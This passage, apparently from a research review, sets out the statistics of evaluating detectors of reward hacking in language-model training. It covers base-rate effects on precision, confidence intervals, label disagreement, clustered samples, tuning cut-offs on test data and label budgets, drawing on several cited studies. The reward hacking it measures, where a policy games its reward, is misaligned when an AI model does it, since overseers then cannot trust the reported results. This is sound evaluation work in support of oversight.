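If half the cases were hacks, the check is strong evidence that GPT-4 applied the researchers' description of hacking well. If only 10 were hacks, GPT-4 may have missed half of them. Readers would need four counts to judge how well it did: hacks flagged, hacks missed, clean cases flagged and clean cases passed.

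### Precision when hacks are rare

About half of the responses that Quan and colleagues tested in RH-Detect are hacks, far more than a developer would expect in an ordinary training run. Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 90% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean responses. With those two rates fixed, 10,000 responses would produce these flags:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
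|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,500 | 175 | 96% |
| 10% | 900 | 315 | 74% |
| 1% | 90 | 347 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 350 | 3% |

When hacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, so that rate has to be measured accurately. The 3.5% false-positive rate on RH-Detect comes from about 2,450 clean responses, which puts the rate between 2.8% and 4.3%. At a 1% base rate, precision is then between 17% and 24%. If the 3.5% had come from 7 false alarms among 200 clean responses, the false-positive rate could be from 1.7% to 7.0%, and precision from 11% to 35%.

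Suppose a developer wants at least half of a detector's flags to be correct when 1% of responses are reward hacks. If the detector catches 90% of the hacks, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.9%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 330 clean responses, even if the detector flags none of them. A study with 50 hacks and 50 clean responses is too small to show this, however well the detector performs.

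If 3% of a policy's responses are hacks, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). Finding no hacks therefore rules out rates much above 3%, but not rates of 2% or 3%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no hacks, the 95% upper limit on the hack rate is 3 divided by the sample size.

This limit assumes that the reviewers recognise every hack they see. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators caught only 35% of wrong answers after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If reviewers caught hacks at that rate, finding no hacks in 100 responses would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

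### Small groups inside large datasets

A large sample can still contain very small groups. The 1,200 responses that Akter and colleagues used to test the Evaluator Stress Test come from 32 experimental conditions. An even split would give each condition 37 or 38 responses, of which only five to eight would be hacks.

The combined detector's recall across all 1,200 responses was 75.2%. About 205 of the responses were hacks, so the interval is roughly 69% to 81%. A condition with seven hacks gives much less information. If the detector caught six of them, its recall would be 86%, with an interval from 49% to 97%.

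Akter and colleagues report recall to three decimal places for every condition, including 0.753 for one summarisation condition. If that were a simple proportion of hacks detected, the condition would need at least 73 hacks, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 0.753. The whole summarisation task has at most about 60, so the figure may be an average over repeated runs. Either way, a developer can't use differences of one or two points between conditions to judge where the detector works best.

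Quan and colleagues have the same problem with one category, interference with the test environment, which has at most 43 responses. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 31 of them correctly, or 72%, with an interval from 57% to 83%. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, got 34 right. A lead of three cases could easily be due to chance, and they describe these results as only indicative.

Large groups give narrow intervals, but a narrow interval doesn't explain a difference. The gap between Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy on the two tool-use sources and on the other four has an interval from 12 to 20 points, so it is not noise. But collecting more responses from the same sources would not show what causes it.

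### Errors and disagreements in the human labels

Confidence intervals account for sampling error, but not for mistakes in the labels. When the two experts in the 200-case check disagreed, they reassessed the case until they reached a consensus. This can correct an oversight, but it also hides how many cases were hard to judge, and Miao and colleagues don't report how often the experts initially agreed. If they differed on 20 cases, another pair of experts might have settled some of them differently, changing GPT-4's agreement rate by several points.

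Akter and colleagues had three people label each response and required at least two to agree. They report a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.78 to 0.81, depending on the task. At a base rate of 17%, a kappa of 0.78 means that two annotators agree on about 94% of responses. But when one of them marks a response as a hack, the other does so only about 82% of the time:

0.17 + 0.78 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.82

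Scoring one annotator against another would therefore give recall and precision of about 82%. The detector's 75% recall looks better against that figure than against 100%.

Label errors distort measured performance most when hacks are rare. If 1,000 responses include 10 hacks, and annotators find all 10 but also wrongly mark 1% of the clean responses, they will label about 20 responses as hacks, and about half of those labels will be wrong. A perfect detector would flag only the 10 real hacks, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

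Researchers sometimes recheck only the cases where the detector and the label disagree. This removes some label errors but favours the detector, because nobody rechecks the cases where both are wrong. It is fairer to also recheck a random sample of the agreements, and to hide the detector's output from the people rechecking.

### Repeated prompts and repeated runs

The formulas so far treat every response as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 200 responses, made up of 10 responses to each of 20 prompts. If the detector misreads one response about a chinchilla, it will probably misread others. The effective sample size is roughly:

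n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 responses provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. A result of 95% correct would then have a confidence interval of about 83% to 99%, instead of 91% to 97%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing standard errors by cluster for this reason, and finds that they can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. Quan and colleagues calculate their intervals with a clustered bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw prompts at random, keep all the responses to each prompt together, and recompute the result. For School of Reward Hacks, for example, they draw from the 1,073 prompts rather than from the 2,046 responses.

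Samples are even smaller for detectors that judge whole training runs. CHERRL's log-reading agent placed the start of hacking within the reference range in four of six runs. The interval for that success rate is 30% to 90%, and thousands more responses from the same six runs would barely narrow it.

Training a detector adds another source of variation. Quan and colleagues trained theirs three times for each held-out source, with different random seeds. AUROC on TRACE rose by 0.026 on average, but it varied enough between seeds that the 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.09. On the Jozdien source it rose by 0.239, with an interval of about 0.20 to 0.27, so that gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Neither interval includes the variation that comes from the choice of test responses.

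### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

In Akter and colleagues' sample of 1,200 responses, which included about 205 hacks, their combined detector had a recall of 75.2%, compared with 68.7% for a judge whose prompt they had hardened against gaming. The combined detector therefore caught about 13 more hacks. If the two detectors had been tested on different hacks, the interval for the difference in recall would run from about −2 to 15 percentage points, and the difference could be due to chance.

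Because both detectors saw the same hacks, a paired comparison can do better. It ignores the hacks that both caught or both missed, and asks how the remaining ones split. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each detector were equally likely to win each disputed case:

| Caught only by the combined detector | Caught only by the hardened judge | Lead | Probability by chance |
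|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 47 | 13 | 0.25 |

The top row would be good evidence that the combined detector finds more hacks, and the bottom row would not. Both rows fit the recall figures that Akter and colleagues report, so we can't tell from the published percentages which is right. Releasing each detector's verdict on each response would let anyone run the test. The split also shows whether combining the detectors is worthwhile. In the bottom row, each detector finds dozens of hacks that the other misses.

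Quan and colleagues publish paired intervals for their experiment on removing the policy's reasoning from transcripts. The interval for the fall in Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC is 0.014 to 0.043, so the reasoning almost certainly helped it. GPT-5 Nano's AUROC didn't change, but its interval is −0.030 to 0.028, so the reasoning may have helped or hurt it about as much as it helped Qwen.

Unusable answers can also distort a comparison. Quan and colleagues got a small gain of 0.018 from reinforcement learning on School of Reward Hacks. Before training, the detector gave a readable probability for only 61% of the responses, and the researchers scored the rest as 0.5. After training, it gave one for 67.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the detector finishing more answers rather than telling hacks and clean responses apart more accurately.

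### Cut-offs chosen on the test data

A detector looks better than it is if researchers choose its cut-off on the same cases they use to report its accuracy. If a detector gives random scores to 20 hacks and 20 clean responses, its accuracy will average 50% at a cut-off fixed in advance, but 59% at whichever cut-off works best on those 40 cases. With 100 of each, the 59% falls to 54%. Trying several prompts, layers or distance measures and reporting the best one inflates the result in the same way.

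Quan and colleagues avoided this by using a cut-off of 50 out of 100 for every model. Akter and colleagues say they chose their cut-off, 0.6, on a separate validation split. But their calibration plot marks 0.6 as the best setting and shows exactly the headline precision and recall there, which suggests that they may have used the same responses to choose the cut-off and to measure precision and recall.

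The effect is probably small in their case. On the three kinds of perturbation they had kept out of development, retuning the cut-off raised F1 only from 0.709 to 0.721. They also tried a cut-off that needs no tuning, the running 90th percentile of recent scores, and F1 was 0.726 instead of 0.734. But in a stable run, that rule flags about a tenth of the responses even if none of them is a hack.

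### How many reference responses an outlier test needs

An outlier detector may need no labelled hacks, but it does need a sample of ordinary responses to establish what is normal. Miao and colleagues' cut-off for Mahalanobis distance is exact only if they estimate the mean and covariance matrix of the reference responses perfectly.

With k dimensions there are k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances to estimate, or 8,256 when k is 128. Errors in these estimates make new responses look farther away than they are. If the vectors follow a normal distribution and N reference responses supply the estimates, the average squared distance of a new clean response is:

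k(N² − 1) / [N(N − k − 2)]

With perfect estimates the average would be k, and the test would flag 1% of clean responses at the usual cut-off (about 168 for 128 dimensions). With finite samples it flags more:

| Reference responses | Average squared distance of a new clean response | Clean responses flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 366 | Nearly all |
| 500 | 173 | About 55% |
| 2,000 | 137 | About 5% |
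| 20,000 | 129 | About 1.2% |

A developer could easily overlook this problem because it appears only on new responses. The 200 reference responses used to compute the estimates have an average squared distance of about 127 from their own mean, and almost none of them would cross the cut-off.

These figures depend on how many dimensions the vectors have when the test runs, and the extra mapping of InfoRM's latent vectors may change that number. If the mapping left only 10 dimensions, 200 reference responses would be nearly enough, and the test would flag about 2% of clean responses. Anyone reproducing the method needs to use the number of dimensions after the mapping to set the cut-off and to decide how many reference responses to collect.

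Instead of relying on theory, a developer can also score 1,000 fresh responses from the reference model and use the tenth-largest distance as the cut-off. This would give a false-positive rate of about 1% whatever the shape of the distribution, but only for prompts like those in the sample. A poor covariance estimate would still make the detector worse at finding hacks.

### Adding automatic labels to human ones

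Automatic labels are cheap but biased, and human labels are expensive. A developer can use a few human labels to correct many automatic ones. Suppose GPT-4 flags 8% of 10,000 responses. People then label a random 200 of them and find 20 hacks. GPT-4 caught 15 of these, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 1 clean response, so it flagged 16 of the 200. The corrected estimate is:

hack rate = 8% + (20 − 16)/200 = 10%

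The human labels alone also give 10%, with a margin of about 4.2 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 2.4 points, which would take about 580 human labels without GPT-4. The margin is narrower because people only need to measure GPT-4's errors, which are rarer than hacks in this example. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea. The estimate is still unbiased if GPT-4 labels poorly, but the margin is wider. The method requires the 200 responses to be a random sample of the 10,000, and any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the estimate.

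Estimating recall is harder, because the missed hacks are scattered among the responses the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 400 of 10,000 responses, and people check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find 160 hacks among the flagged responses, which suggests 320 in total, and 2 among the unflagged ones, which suggests 96 missed hacks. The estimated recall is 320 / (320 + 96), or 77%.

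If reviewers find 2 hacks in a sample of 200 unflagged responses, the confidence interval for the rate of missed hacks is 0.3% to 3.6%. Across 9,600 unflagged responses, that means 26 to 343 missed hacks, so recall could be anywhere from 48% to 92%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, so the developer should spend most of any extra labelling budget on them. If reviewers read only what the detector flags, as they mostly did in Gabor and colleagues' study of coding problems, they can measure precision but learn almost nothing about recall.

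### How many labels to collect

Imagine a developer who expects about 2% of a policy's responses to be hacks. The developer wants to know the detector's recall to within about 10 percentage points, and to show that at least half of its flags are correct. If recall is around 80%, the number of hacks needed is:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5, or 62

At a base rate of 2%, finding 62 hacks takes about 3,100 randomly chosen responses. The table compares a plausible result from that sample with one from 200 responses:

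| | 200 responses | 3,100 responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hacks in the sample | 4 | 62 |
| Hacks caught | 3 | 50 |
| False alarms | 2 | 30 |
| Recall | 75% (30–95%) | 81% (69–89%) |
| Precision | 60% (23–88%) | 63% (52–72%) |

The two samples give similar percentages, but only the larger one meets the developer's aims. If two people each spend three minutes labelling every response, the larger sample takes 310 hours of work. The 3,100 responses should each answer a different prompt, and the developer must set the cut-off before seeing the labels.

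The developer could add hacks from elsewhere with much less effort, by prompting a model to write 62 hacked responses or by training a policy on a reward with a planted bias. The interval for recall would be just as narrow, but it would apply only to the prompted or planted hacks, not to the ones the policy learns by itself.
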